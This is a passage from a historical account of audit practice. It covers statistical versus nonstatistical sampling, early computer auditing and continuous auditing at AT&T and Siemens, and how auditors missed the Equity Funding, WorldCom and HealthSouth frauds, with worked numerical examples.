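In an example from the PCAOB, the auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of 5%. A sample of 60 with no deviations may be good enough, while two or more deviations may mean that the risk is too high. The example doesn't cover a single deviation, which, as with the 59 sales, puts the upper limit on the deviation rate well above 5%. An auditor who calculates that limit would therefore have to do more work, while one who relies on judgment could accept or reject the result.

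ISA 530 and AS 2315 both allow nonstatistical sampling. ISA 530 counts a sample as statistical only if the auditor selects it at random and evaluates the results with probability theory. Under AS 2315, the auditor chooses between the two approaches on cost and effectiveness. A properly designed nonstatistical sample should ordinarily be at least about as large as an efficient statistical one. To be sure it is, someone has to work out the statistical sample size, so nonstatistical sampling saves work mainly in selecting the sample and evaluating the results.

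These rules have been stable. AS 2315 still has its 1983 effective date, and the amendment due on 15 December 2026 changes only the paragraph on nonsampling risk.

### The retreat from statistical sampling

Almost all the large firms used statistical approaches around 1980, but almost none did by 1992, according to earlier research cited by Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*. Gilbertson and Herron give two pieces of evidence for the change. In 1992 Sullivan, of the profession's Public Oversight Board, could not recall a single use of statistical sampling in peer reviews of 742 audit engagements. In 1998 Elder and Allen examined 64 audits by three large firms. The auditors had often selected items by statistical methods, which makes it possible to calculate a valid upper limit on error, but none had used statistics to evaluate the results.

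The reasons for the retreat are less well documented. Cost was probably one, since firms had to train staff, design each sample and select the items. Disappointment may have been another. Broderick reported in 1974 that many auditors had expected statistics to reduce their samples dramatically, but that those who followed the experts' advice often needed larger samples than expected. Monetary unit sampling also created extra work because its cautious limits made acceptable balances look doubtful. Once SAS 39 treated both kinds of sample as acceptable evidence, auditors gained no formal advantage from the added expense and work.

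Hall, Hunton and Pierce's well-known 2002 survey, which reported that most audit samples were nonstatistical, can no longer count as evidence. Martin's index of articles in *Accounting Horizons*, *Accounting Horizons 2015*, lists its retraction in September 2015. According to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015), Bentley University concluded that James Hunton had fabricated data in two other papers. The American Accounting Association then retracted 25 more because his co-authors could not supply the data or confirm that the studies had taken place as described. The association found no evidence that the co-authors knew. Gilbertson and Herron also cite a figure of 85% for nonstatistical samples, from a survey that Hall and others published in 2000. That survey covered the same three groups as the retracted one, in accounting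 firms, companies and government, so it is safer to disregard its figure too.

### Six large firms in 2015

Christensen and colleagues asked open-ended questions of the sampling experts at the national offices of the four largest accounting firms and two other international firms. By then, some firms had returned to statistical methods. Four of the six emphasised these methods for testing amounts, mostly using monetary unit sampling. The firms were evenly divided on using them for tests of controls.

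The firms' typical settings for tests of controls assume no deviations and imply samples of 22 to 59 items. A sample of 22 gives 90% confidence that the deviation rate is below 10%, and a sample of 59 gives 95% confidence that it is below 5%. One firm went as low as 60% confidence, which the researchers thought it might use when the auditor does not give a separate opinion on the controls.

In tests of amounts, every firm's highest confidence level was about 95%, but the lowest ranged from 30% at one firm to 63% at another. The first firm used 30% when inherent and control risks were low and analytical procedures were effective. On the wholesaler's receivables, 30% confidence requires a sample of 12 dollars, 63% requires 34 and 95% requires 100. When the sample is small, most of the assurance depends on the judgments in the audit risk model. The audit is not necessarily weak, because the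 auditor may have strong evidence from elsewhere.

Firms also differed on what to do after finding an error. Two firms allowed the auditor to double a sample of controls and accept the control if no more deviations turned up. This makes the auditor more likely to accept a bad control. If staff break a rule 10% of the time, a sample of 22 will show no deviations about 9.8% of the time. If the auditor also accepts the control after finding one deviation in the first 22 items and none in the next 22, the chance of wrongly accepting it rises to 12.2%. Another firm rarely extended its samples, because it expected to find more deviations.

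Errors in amounts caused more confusion. One expert said that teams sometimes failed to project an error because it was small. In the wholesaler's audit, an error of $200 in a balance of $500 raised the upper limit by almost $70,000, so failing to project a small error can change the auditor's conclusion. Another expert said that most auditors could not recalculate a projection by hand and did not understand which errors led to large projections. Teams can also declare an error an anomaly and leave it out of the projection. One firm prohibited this, while another reported that its teams did it in fewer than half of their sampling applications and did not have to consult anyone outside the team.

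These answers describe firms' policies and their experts' impressions. Inspectors who read the working papers can see how far teams follow them.

### Seven firms in Britain

In 2023, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, compared the sampling methods of PwC, Deloitte, KPMG, EY, Mazars, BDO and Grant Thornton for its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*. FRC staff entered the same case into each firm's sample-size calculator: a population of £31.5 million, performance materiality of £1.2 million, a significant risk, and no evidence from controls or other procedures. The calculators gave sample sizes of 71 to 79 items.

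Most of the firms started from the same AICPA guide, which helps explain the close agreement. At 95% confidence, the zero-error formula for monetary unit sampling gives 3.00 × 31.5 / 1.2, or 79 items. A sample of 71 corresponds to about 93% confidence.

The differences are larger when the auditor judges the risk to be lower or claims other evidence. The confidence levels below are the general ranges the FRC found, and the sample sizes come from applying the same formula to the £31.5 million.

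| Auditor's assessment of the risk | Confidence required | Items to sample without other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significant | 90–95% | 61–79 |
| High | 80–90% | 43–61 |
| Medium | 70% | 32 |
| Low | 33–50% | 11–19 |

The FRC reports that auditors interpret 95% confidence as a 95% probability that the balance is free of material misstatement. This is a mistake, as with the 59 sales, because the 95% describes the procedure, not the particular balance.

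Many firms also assign a confidence level to other evidence, such as 40 to 60% for analytical procedures and 20 to 60% for data analytics. In an illustration in the review, an auditor who needs 90% confidence obtains 60% from controls and 30% from a sample, and adds the two. The audit risk model multiplies the risks instead, which gives a combined risk of 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 and a combined confidence of 72%. To reach 90%, the auditor would need 75% confidence from the sample, which means testing 37 items from the £31.5 million instead of 10. The illustration is generic, and the FRC's web page is an unchecked machine conversion of the original document, so the example does not show that any firm's calculator adds confidence levels.

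For controls that operate many times a day, the firms' samples ranged from 10 to 60 items. With 90% confidence, a sample of 10 with no deviations rules out only deviation rates above about 21%, while a sample of 60 with none rules out rates above about 4%. The FRC nevertheless found the firms' tolerable deviation rates broadly similar, and noted that firms seldom use the smallest and largest samples. One firm did not base these sample sizes on any statistical model. Some others initially struggled to explain how they had derived their methods, in some cases because the methods were decades old.

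FRC staff also looked at eight inspections under way in 2022/23 and at earlier findings on sampling. Audit teams often reduced their samples because of evidence from other procedures, but usually did not explain why that evidence was good enough. Several had overestimated it and tested too few items to support a conclusion. In two cases, teams tested more than they needed to. Others tested every item above 50% of performance materiality without considering why 50% was the right threshold. These faults support part of Broderick's complaint, since teams had used a subjective number to justify a smaller sample. They also support Stringer's view that auditors should state their assumptions, because the inspectors could not review judgments that teams had not recorded.

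### Judgment and haphazard selection

The best argument for choosing items by judgment is that it lets auditors use what they know about the client, which random selection does not. An auditor who knows that the wholesaler's sales manager was short of his target in December may examine every large sale the manager entered in the last week of the year. This could expose more invented sales than a random sample of the same size. The FRC praised one team for understanding its population well, choosing specific items according to risk and documenting its reasons.

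However, the auditor cannot project the results of such a test to the untested items. If five of 20 suspicious sales are false, it does not follow that a quarter of the others are. A clean result for the 20 is also little evidence about the remaining sales. Both standards therefore let auditors examine the risky items separately and sample from the rest.

Haphazard selection is harder to defend because it uses neither the auditor's knowledge nor random numbers. The auditor picks items without a structured technique and tries to imitate a random sample by avoiding conscious bias, for example by not skipping documents that are hard to find. But people can still favour some items without noticing.

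Suppose that staff broke a control on 5% of transactions, and that the papers for these transactions are in thick, untidy files. A random sample of 60 has a 4.6% chance of missing them all. If an auditor's reluctance to open such files halves the chance of picking one of these transactions at each draw, the chance of missing them all rises to 22%. The auditor would need about 122 items to bring it back to 4.6%, and no sample would be large enough if the auditor never opened the untidy files. Where a firm imposes a penalty on nonstatistical samples, the AICPA's guide suggests enlarging them by 10 to 50%. A 50% increase, to 90 items, would still leave a 10% chance of missing them all.

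Experimental researchers have given similar advice. Hall, Herron and colleagues published a study in 2001 on whether larger samples reduce the influence of a population's characteristics on haphazard selection. They recommended random selection for critical tests and urged standard-setters to reconsider when to allow haphazard selection. Christensen and colleagues cite work from 2012 as some evidence that auditors struggle to select unbiased samples without a random method. Yet five of the six firms they studied allowed haphazard selection in tests of controls, and only one of those five required a larger sample when auditors used it.

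Haphazard selection made more sense when auditors worked from paper records. It can still be reasonable in a stock count, where the auditor picks goods from the warehouse floor to check whether the inventory list includes them. For most other tests, a spreadsheet can draw a random sample in moments.

Statistical sampling may also reduce the damages auditors pay when an audit fails. Gilbertson and Herron gave 81 jurors whose trials had been settled, and 41 business students, a case in which auditors had examined 1% of the items and missed fraudulent sales invoices. The sampling method did not significantly affect whether participants found the auditors negligent, but they awarded higher damages when the sample was nonstatistical. Those who found negligence would have wanted the auditors to examine over 17% of the items, so an auditor who used statistical sampling would still have to explain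 to a jury why a sample covering so little of the population can be adequate.

In several of the British inspections, the sample-size calculator recorded the selection as "Random" when the team had picked the items haphazardly. This sometimes led to potentially inaccurate projections of error. After the review, all seven firms agreed to consider changing their guidance to make random selection the preferred method.

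## Audit software and continuous auditing, 1960s to 2010s

The paper files that auditors had worked from since Dicksee's day began to disappear in the 1950s. IBM's 305 RAMAC computer, introduced in 1956, could store 5 million characters on disk, enough for 50,000 customer or stock records of 100 characters each. IBM asked Price Waterhouse, the accounting firm that had audited McKesson & Robbins, to study how such machines affected internal control, and published the results as *In-Line Electronic Accounting, Internal Control and Audit Trail*.

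### What happened to the paper trail

Offices with punched-card machines sorted the day's transactions into batches, ran each batch through one operation after another, and kept the results on cards, tapes or printed lists. The RAMAC took each order as it arrived and did nearly all the accounting in one go. For the shop's order of ten hedge trimmers from the wholesaler, it would have looked up the shop's account, taken the trimmers out of stock and printed an invoice for $1,200. It would also have added that sum to the shop's debt and updated the sales totals, and the invoice might be the only part of this that anyone saw on paper.

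This left an auditor with little to check. The machine produced no intermediate records, and each new balance overwrote the old one, so nobody could look up what the shop had owed the day before. The original orders might sit in a drawer in no useful sequence, because processing them did not require sorting. A single program now did the work of the sales, stock and receivables clerks, whose separate records had served as a check on one another.

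Price Waterhouse recommended separating three other groups instead: those who supplied the data, those who ran the machine and those who reviewed the results. It also wanted companies to add up the data before the cards went in and compare the total with the machine's. The total did not have to be meaningful. Adding up customers' identification numbers, for example, would reveal a missing card. The comparison would not detect an invented order added to the pile before the first count.

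### Around the computer or through it

Some accountants thought the machine made little difference to their work. Wacek (1959), in *A Study of Effects of Mechanical Devices in Accounting on Auditing*, a master's thesis from Kansas, reported the view that only the original records and the final results had to be right, and that the stages in between were "mechanical detail". Auditors later called this approach auditing around the computer. The auditor takes a sample of orders, works out by hand what the invoices and balances should be, and compares the answers with the printouts. The auditor needs printouts but doesn't need to understand the program, and the sample may not include the unusual transactions that the program gets wrong.

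Auditing through the computer means testing the program itself. Wacek described the usual tool, a test deck of punched cards with made-up transactions, some designed to break the rules. The auditor worked out the correct results in advance and then watched the machine process the cards.

The RAMAC's credit check is easy to test this way. The machine added the new order to the customer's balance and subtracted the credit limit. If the answer was negative, it released the invoice. If it was positive, it marked the invoice for the credit department and left the balance alone. With a limit of $5,000, three test cards might look like this (the amounts are invented):

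| Balance before the order | Order | Balance plus order, minus limit | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3,000 | $1,200 | −$800 | Invoice released |
| $4,500 | $1,200 | +$700 | Referred to the credit department |
| $3,800 | $1,200 | $0 | Not stated in the description |

The third card tests an answer of zero, which Price Waterhouse's description doesn't cover. The programmer must have chosen to treat zero as either negative or positive, perhaps without asking anybody.

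Test decks need far fewer items than sampling does. An auditor must examine dozens of sales to check whether a clerk applies the credit limit, because the clerk may forget on some days. A program handles identical orders the same way, so a single card can test a rule.

A test deck checks only the rules the auditor thinks to test. Suppose a programmer has exempted a friend's account from the credit limit, and 40 of the year's 10,000 invoices go to that friend. A test deck will not reveal this unless it includes the friend's account. An auditor who works around the computer with a random sample of 60 invoices has about a 79% chance of missing all 40. The programmer could also load an unaltered version of the program for the auditor's visit and restore the altered one afterwards.

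The American profession responded by also looking at the people around the program. According to van den Heuvel's *Evolution of IT auditing in a nutshell*, the AICPA published guidance on computer audits in the late 1960s and later distinguished general controls from application controls. The credit check is an application control, while rules about who may change the program are general controls. If the general controls are weak, a successful test of the credit check shows only that it worked on the day of the test.

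Auditors could narrow this gap with an integrated test facility. They set up a dummy entity, such as a fictitious customer, in the company's live files and sent test orders through alongside real ones. This tested the program the company was actually using, and could be done at any time of year. It worked best if the staff did not know which customer was the dummy. Someone then had to remove the dummy sales, because leaving them in would misstate the accounts.

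### Auditape

Auditape, a 1960s system from Stringer's firm, Haskins & Sells, was a set of ready-made programs on magnetic tape. Auditors could run them on a client's files by filling in specifications, without writing a new program for each client. Software of this kind became known as generalized audit software.

With Auditape, an auditor could add up a receivables file, pick out all the balances with a given feature, or draw a sample. Computers are especially useful for monetary unit sampling because they can easily calculate the running total it requires over every balance in the ledger, which is tedious to do by hand.

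A query over the whole file could also catch things that a test deck missed. If a programmer had exempted a friend from the credit limit, the auditor could list every customer whose balance exceeded the limit and find the friend without knowing about the exemption. The friend would not have appeared on the list if the programmer had instead raised the friend's limit to $1 million. The auditor also had to make sure that the client had handed over the real file, and all of it, for example by comparing its total with the general ledger.

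According to Van den Heuvel, some in the profession were wary of the new tools. They worried about the cost of training and whether computer specialists and other auditors could work together, but a consensus later formed that all auditors had to update their skills.

### Embedded audit modules

Even with audit software, auditors usually tested transactions after the event, sometimes many months later. In 1989, Groomer and Murthy proposed building the auditor's tests into the client's database application, to run as transactions came in. This was an early form of continuous auditing, the automated testing of records as they are created or soon afterwards.

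The wholesaler requires a manager to approve large credit sales. When a clerk enters the $1,200 sale, the embedded module checks for that approval. If there is none, the module copies the sale, the time and the clerk's user name to a separate file for the auditor, but the sale can still go through. The same module might also multiply the list price by ten, the number of trimmers sold, and compare the result with the invoice. The approval check is a test of controls and the price check is a substantive test. Groomer and Murthy meant their approach to serve for both.

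The module captures the evidence before anyone can overwrite it, which addresses the problem of erased balances that Price Waterhouse had complained about. But the auditor's code then runs inside a system the company needs for its daily business. Vasarhelyi (1996), in *The CPAS / CCM experiences*, warned that such probes could slow the system down, and advised installing them when the company was changing its software anyway. As a less disruptive alternative, he suggested that auditors copy the traces of transactions that databases already keep for backup and recovery, and run the tests on a separate workstation.

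### The Bell Laboratories system

Vasarhelyi had worked on the best-known early system of this kind, the Continuous Process Audit System (CPAS), built at AT&T Bell Laboratories. The project began after internal auditors identified the company's large computer systems as a potentially very large exposure. *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989) describes the project. Vasarhelyi and Halper designed CPAS for AT&T's internal auditors, who had to audit large, paperless, real-time systems (*The Continuous Audit of Online Systems*, 2018, reprint of a 1991 article).

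CPAS took copies of reports that those systems already produced, sent the copies over a network to an independent workstation, and extracted the figures into a database. It had no code inside the systems. Auditors saw each system as a flowchart on screen and could click down from an overview to individual modules. Vasarhelyi called this approach "measurement" and reserved "monitoring" for software that could check a process while it was running and interrupt it.

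CPAS used the figures from the reports as metrics. For a billing system, these included the number of bills to be issued, the number held back because of serious data errors, and the total amount billed. CPAS compared each metric with a standard and displayed an alarm if the metric exceeded it.

Equations called analytics connected the metrics. One of them was, in effect,

amount billed = invoices received − invoices that failed the checks − increase in invoices held back

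Suppose a billing system receives invoices worth $5,000,000 in a day, rejects $40,000 worth, and has $60,000 more on hold at the end of the day than at the start. It should have billed $4,900,000. If its report shows $4,780,000, the auditor has to find out what happened to the other $120,000. The test covers every invoice but compares only totals, so, like a control account, it doesn't detect an invoice sent to the wrong customer.

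Totals become harder to compare when the unit changes on the way. Vasarhelyi illustrated this with a fictitious system for billing long-distance telephone calls, shown here in simplified form:

| Step | What the auditor counts |
| --- | --- |
| Receive tapes from local telephone companies | Tapes |
| Create data sets | Data sets |
| Split the calls by billing system | Data sets, calls, minutes |
| Post the calls to customers' accounts | Calls, minutes, accounts |
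| Work out the price of each call | Minutes, dollars, accounts |
| Apply special tariffs | Dollars before and after, minutes, calls |
| Print and send the bills | Bills, customers, calls, dollars |

A transition ratio links one unit to the next, and a stability ratio sets how much variation to expect. If a minute costs 20 cents on average, give or take 3%, then 1,000,000 minutes should cost between $194,000 and $206,000. Vasarhelyi called the links between steps continuity equations.

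He recommended four levels of alarm. The first concerned faults in the auditing system itself. The second went to the managers who ran the operation. The third called in the auditor for an "exception audit", and the fourth warned top management of a serious crisis. Setting the thresholds was hard, and he thought most organizations probably lacked the data and experience to do it. They would have to learn by running such a system.

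The developers tried the prototype on two very large financial systems. To write the rules, they interviewed auditors and read old working papers, and they needed many more experts than they had planned. Vasarhelyi concluded that the method probably cost more to start than a traditional audit, but that it let auditors repeat daily what they would otherwise have done once a year and step in only when an alarm went off. He had helped build the system, and he supported the claim that its results were "deeper and more reliable" with an argument about the method, not a count of the errors it found.

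### The Siemens pilot

A later project at Siemens focused on controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had required American listed companies to report on their internal controls over financial reporting, which meant much more testing. *Continuous IT System Auditing* (Walker, 2015), a master's thesis that draws on published accounts of the project, reports that auditing one Siemens site and its SAP accounting software took almost 70 person-days. The company expected to audit each site only once every two years.

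*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018, a reprint of a 2006 paper) describes the pilot in Siemens's American IT audit department. The monitor ran separately from the company's SAP system and could read from it but not write to it. It therefore couldn't damage the accounts, and it didn't slow down every posting with a test, as an embedded module might.

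Many controls in such software are settings, such as one that prevents the same employee from creating a supplier and paying it. A traditional auditor might look at a sample of payments to see whether different people had handled the two steps, whereas a monitoring program can check the setting every day. As with the test deck, one correct setting is evidence about all the payments that passed through it while it was switched on.

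The harder part was turning the written audit programme into something a computer could carry out. A person has to judge whether passwords are strong enough, but a computer can check that the minimum length is at least 12 characters. Alles and colleagues concluded that people "grossly underestimated" how much of an audit could be formalized in this way. By Walker's account, Siemens first estimated that it could automate 25% of its audit actions and later found that it could automate 68%. Elsewhere in the thesis, Walker says the 2006 paper found that half of the controls needed little or no change and that another quarter could be re-engineered, which would bring the total to about 75%.

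Both figures are shares of audit steps, which differ in length and importance. The remaining third presumably contained much of the judgment. Siemens expected some of those steps to become unnecessary because the automated evidence was more frequent and more consistent. The evidence may well be both, but a daily check of the password setting cannot show that an administrator shares her password, which an auditor might learn by talking to her.

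Walker also scales up the figures the company used to justify the project and estimates that a $1 million investment would save $53 million in the first year. The calculation assumes that automating 68% of the steps saves 68% of the labour. It leaves out the cost of dealing with the alarms, and nobody measured the result.

Alarms were one of the main difficulties in continuous auditing. If someone relaxes a single setting that applies to 500 users, a naive monitor may raise 500 alarms, and the auditor may overlook an unrelated one among them. Alles and colleagues called this an alarm flood. They arranged the alarms in a hierarchy so that related ones could be handled together, and sent each kind to people with the right role. This reduces the number of alarms each person has to read but does not make the alarms more accurate. Even a test with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms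 when real problems are rare.

### Predicting what the records should look like

A fixed ratio such as 20 cents a minute works for telephone bills but less well for a company's purchases, where goods arrive days after the order and payments follow weeks after that. Kogan and colleagues (2014) tested a more flexible version on purchasing data from a large health-care provider. The first layer of their system applied fixed rules to individual records. The second used statistical models of past data to predict what the business process should produce, and flagged large departures.

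Widening the permitted range reduces false alarms but makes such a model miss more real errors. Suppose it predicts the value of the goods a company receives each day, and its prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10,000. If the auditor investigates any day that is more than $20,000 from the prediction, 250 working days will produce 11 or 12 false alarms on average. The model will flag a false receipt of $30,000 about 84% of the time, but one of $10,000 only 16% of the time. A false receipt of $1,200 hardly changes the chance of an alarm. If the auditor widens the range to $30,000, the model will average less than one false alarm a year, but the chance of catching the $30,000 receipt drops to 50%.

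This layer is therefore unlikely to catch a thief who keeps the amounts small, and the auditor has to rely on the rules for individual records. Because the model learns from past data, it will also come to treat a fraud as normal if the fraud grows slowly and nobody notices. Kogan and colleagues simulated auditors investigating and correcting problems day by day, so that each new prediction was based on cleaner data. They concluded that continuous auditing of complete data could give better results, but only if auditors changed how they worked.

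### Why internal auditors took it up first

Continuous auditing was originally meant for independent auditors as well as internal ones. Walker quotes a 1999 definition from the American and Canadian institutes of accountants, under which independent auditors would give written assurance at the same time as the events they reported on, or shortly afterwards. In practice, internal auditors became the main promoters of continuous auditing.

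Cost explains much of this. Most of the expense comes at the start, when somebody has to learn how the company's systems work and write the rules. An internal audit department can spread that expense over years of daily tests on the same systems. An outside firm would have to repeat much of the work for each client and could then lose the client to a competitor. It also usually has to deliver only one opinion a year.

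Internal auditors can also get data more easily than external auditors, though even they have trouble. One internal audit manager quoted by Walker complained less about the IT department refusing requests than about how long the data took to arrive. An external auditor who wants a permanent connection needs the client to let an outsider's software connect to its accounting systems, which raises the worries about security and slow systems that Vasarhelyi described.

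Continuous auditing can also threaten an auditor's independence. An outside auditor who builds the system that catches a client's errors comes close to running one of the client's internal controls, and would later have to judge whether it worked. Internal auditors face a milder version of this problem. Walker distinguishes continuous auditing, which belongs to the auditors, from continuous monitoring, which belongs to management and the IT department, though both may use the same software and alarms. *GTAG 3 Continuous Auditing*, published by the IIA, the internal auditors' professional body, advises internal auditors to test management's monitoring continually alongside their own continuous auditing.

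External auditors can still benefit from their clients' systems. Another manager told interviewers that the company now performed all the Sarbanes-Oxley testing that its external auditor would otherwise have done. Walker argues that external auditors can rely on this work because the tools give unbiased output, but whether the output is unbiased depends on who controls the tools. A manager who can change the accounting system may also be able to change the monitoring software, raise its thresholds or redirect its alarms. Walker warns against letting the administrator who runs a logging system review its logs, because that person could alter the evidence.

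The separate, read-only design at Siemens helps, because the people who run the accounts need not have access to the monitor. But the monitor still depends on what the accounting system shows it. If it reads a setting every night at midnight, an administrator can switch the control off in the morning, make a payment and switch it back on before the next reading. Dicksee's contemporaries knew a slower version of this trick from ledger balances altered overnight. Transactions outside the system are out of reach altogether, as *Design and Implementation of Continuous Monitoring and Auditing in SAP* acknowledges. (Process mining, a later technique, reconstructs the order of events from system logs but depends on those records too.)

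### How widely companies use it

Adoption figures for continuous auditing vary a good deal, probably because people define it differently. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2018; first published in 2008) cites a 2006 PwC survey in which half of the responding firms used some form of it. "Some form" would include a company with a single weekly script that searches for duplicate payments.

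Researchers who interviewed companies in more detail found less adoption. Walker reproduces a four-stage scale from a 2012 study, running from traditional auditing to fully shared automated controls. All the companies in that study fell between the first and second stages. Many had begun with quick successes, such as switching on tools already in their software. Their motives were often practical, as one manager explained: "Nobody likes to test 50 things over and over again."

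A survey reported in Compact's *Continuous auditing continuous monitoring* also found low adoption. Respondents understood the benefits but did not know how to apply the method to their own organization or make a business case for it. This fits Vasarhelyi's experience at AT&T, where the expense came before the knowledge of how to set the alarms.

These figures are too old to show how many companies use continuous auditing now. TSCPA's *The Future of the Audit* (2025), based on interviews and a survey of auditors, calls the future of auditing a "reinvention" of its principles, which suggests that its writers think most of the change is still to come.

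## Frauds that audits missed, 1973 to the 2020s

By the 1970s auditors could calculate their sampling risk and search a client's files by computer, but they still approved accounts that contained enormous frauds, as their predecessors had at McKesson & Robbins. Investigations and testimony show what was false in several of these frauds and how it got past the auditors, in enough detail to consider whether a larger sample, or a test of every record, would have exposed them.

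### Equity Funding

Equity Funding Corporation of America sold mutual fund shares and life insurance as a package. A customer might buy $1,000 of fund shares, borrow $400 against them, and use the loan to pay the first year's insurance premium. An auditor therefore had to check both the loans and the policies, and staff had invented many of each.

According to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), Equity Funding's insurance subsidiary claimed $3.2 billion of life insurance in force at the end of 1972, of which about $2.1 billion was fictitious. Another $61 million of the loans, or 61% of the total, were also fictitious.

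The subsidiary got real cash for the fictitious policies by passing the risk on to other insurers. On a policy with a $400 premium, these reinsurers paid it about $320 net in the first year. From the second year on, the subsidiary owed them the $400 premium each year but had no customer to collect it from. If it raised the money by inventing more policies, it needed 1.25 new ones for each old one, so the fraud had to grow every year to continue.

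With two thirds of the insurance fictitious, even a tiny sample would almost certainly have included some of it. If an auditor had drawn five policies at random, in proportion to the amount insured, the chance that all five were genuine would have been about 0.5%. But when the auditors selected a fictitious policy, staff hid the fraud by forging the policy, the application and the medical report, or by handing over the papers of a real policy that had since ended.

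Staff used a different method to hide the false loan total. No individual loans backed that figure in the general ledger, so when the auditors needed a list for the 1972 audit, staff had the computer print the genuine loans repeatedly until they added up to the right sum. Every line on the list therefore had a real file behind it, but staff risked the auditors picking the same loan twice. In an invented example with 10,000 genuine loans, each listed three times, a random sample of 100 lines would have a 28% chance of including some loan more than once, and a sample of 200 lines would have a 74% chance.

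Staff had prepared for this too, by leaving the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number off the list. Three digits allow only 1,000 different numbers, so repeats would have looked innocent. If the auditors picked a loan twice, staff produced either a forgery or the file of another loan with the same balance and last three digits. When the auditors wanted to write to the borrower, the second letter went to an employee or a friend, who knew what to answer. An auditor with the full loan numbers could have found the repeats by sorting the list, without opening any files.

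The company also claimed to own $24 million of bonds, supposedly held by a bank in Chicago. It rented an office in the city under a name very close to the bank's, and posted letters there so that postal workers would get used to delivering the bank's mail to that address. The auditors then wrote a letter to confirm the bonds, but forgot to post it. For several days nothing arrived, and the conspirators feared that the letter had gone to the real bank. When it finally came, an officer of the company apparently signed it and sent it back.

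The committee concluded that customary procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud. But it did not investigate what the auditors had done, and it belonged to their own professional body, which had an interest in blaming people rather than the standards. A jury convicted three of the accountants in May 1975. The details of the fraud partly support the committee's conclusion. The invented loans at one subsidiary did not match the invented policies at the other, so an auditor who compared the two sets of books would have found contradictions throughout.

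One gap in customary practice did help the fraud. Auditors of insurance companies seldom wrote to policyholders, because a policy is a promise to pay and a company has little reason to exaggerate what it owes. Reinsurance had created a reason to exaggerate. The committee suggested that auditors sometimes write to policyholders in such cases.

The fraud came to light in March 1973 after a former officer, Ronald Secrist, described it to a securities analyst. Garrett (1973), then chairman of the SEC, responded to press reports that the agency had heard of problems on 9 March but did not suspend trading in the shares until 28 March.

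### WorldCom

WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, paid other companies to carry calls over their networks, and these line costs were its largest expense. In *Report of Investigation* (2003), Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, three new members of WorldCom's board, describe how senior managers moved $3.852 billion of line costs from expenses to assets in 2001 and early 2002. Their inquiry found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries in all.

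Suppose the garden-tools wholesaler pays a $1,200 telephone bill. Its profit this year falls by $1,200 if it records the bill as an expense, but by only $120 if it records it as equipment that will last ten years. WorldCom misclassified its costs in this way, but it had paid the money to real suppliers, so letters to banks and suppliers would have revealed nothing wrong.

An auditor could not have found WorldCom's fraud by sampling the line costs it recorded as expenses. The Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom* reports that the company treated $14.7 billion of its 2001 line costs as expenses and misclassified another $3.055 billion. The misclassified costs were no longer in the expense accounts, so no sample drawn from those accounts could include them.

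On the asset side, the auditor, Arthur Andersen, checked a handful of construction projects and the paperwork that authorized capital spending. The false entries had no projects or authorizations behind them. According to one employee, the company's controller said this was why Andersen had not audited any of them. Because the entries were not on the list Andersen sampled from, a sample ten times as large would also have missed them.

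A sample drawn from the asset accounts would have worked well, because the false entries were few and very large. One was for exactly $560,000,000 and another for $797,725,000. WorldCom reported roughly $7 billion of capital spending for the first three quarters of 2001. An auditor using monetary unit sampling would have needed to select only 13 dollars, evenly spaced through that total, to be certain of including the $560 million entry. Nobody had forged convincing documents, and some of the company's huge entries had only a Post-it note as support.

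Andersen apparently asked several times for access to WorldCom's computerized general ledger, and WorldCom's managers refused. Andersen also asked every quarter for a list of the large entries that headquarters made after the quarter closed, but its working papers contain no such list. Beresford and colleagues found no sign that Andersen complained to the board's audit committee about any of this. They could not interview Andersen's staff and saw only some of its documents, so their account of Andersen's reasons is incomplete.

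Without the ledger, Andersen relied heavily on WorldCom's internal controls and on quarter-to-quarter comparisons. It would have questioned a jump in line costs, but the purpose of the fraud was to prevent one. Managers wanted to report line costs of about 42% of revenue when the true figure was usually above 50%. The steady ratio reassured Andersen, although the whole industry was in trouble. The audit risk model treats such comparisons as a separate check, but the managers who misstated WorldCom's costs also made sure that the figures would pass it.

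In October 1999, the SEC's chief accountant had warned of a similar weakness. He pointed out that auditors relied on internal controls for much of their assurance, while the managers responsible for those controls were the ones committing frauds.

Andersen also missed several warnings:

- In October 2000, WorldCom employees in Britain told Andersen's London team that American managers had ordered a $33.6 million reduction in their recorded line costs, without any supporting documents. Andersen's American team asked those managers about it and seems to have accepted the answer.
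- In June 2001, the audit team held a meeting to imagine how managers might cheat. It named both improper capitalization of costs and late entries by headquarters as significant risks, judged them unlikely, and did not change its plan.
- For the first nine months of 2001, one schedule in Andersen's papers showed $2.7 billion of finished projects leaving the construction account. Another showed $5.6 billion. Nobody seems to have asked about the difference.

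WorldCom's internal auditors also had a chance to find the fraud in 2001. More than three months before the company confessed, they received a chart that attributed $2.3 billion of capital spending to "Corporate", and one of them asked what the spending was for. Their final report left out most of the sum and explained the omission in a footnote.

In May 2002 they looked again, and an employee mentioned "prepaid capacity", a term he said he did not understand. Gene Morse, a manager in internal audit, quickly found the first entry once he got into the journal entry system. Robert Pierson, who worked in operations, had already found the entries after searching the ledger for about ten minutes.

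Both men had a clue before they began, so an auditor without one would have found the entries less easily. Headquarters staff routinely made large, round entries, and some of these may have been legitimate. Even so, a list of every entry above $100 million would have been short enough for one person to read. Later in 2002, American standard-setters told auditors to test journal entries in every audit.

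### HealthSouth

WorldCom's false entries were so large that almost any look at the ledger would have revealed them. At HealthSouth, an American chain of surgery and rehabilitation centres, some of the false entries were deliberately small.

The SEC's *Commission Action Seeks Injunction, Money Penalties, Officer and Director Bar* (2003) alleged that HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999. Prosecutors later put the figure at $2.7 billion over seven years. The false balances allegedly included $370 million of cash and $1 billion of fixed assets, according to an opening statement in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth* (2004). Fifteen executives had pleaded guilty by then. A jury acquitted the former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, in 2005.

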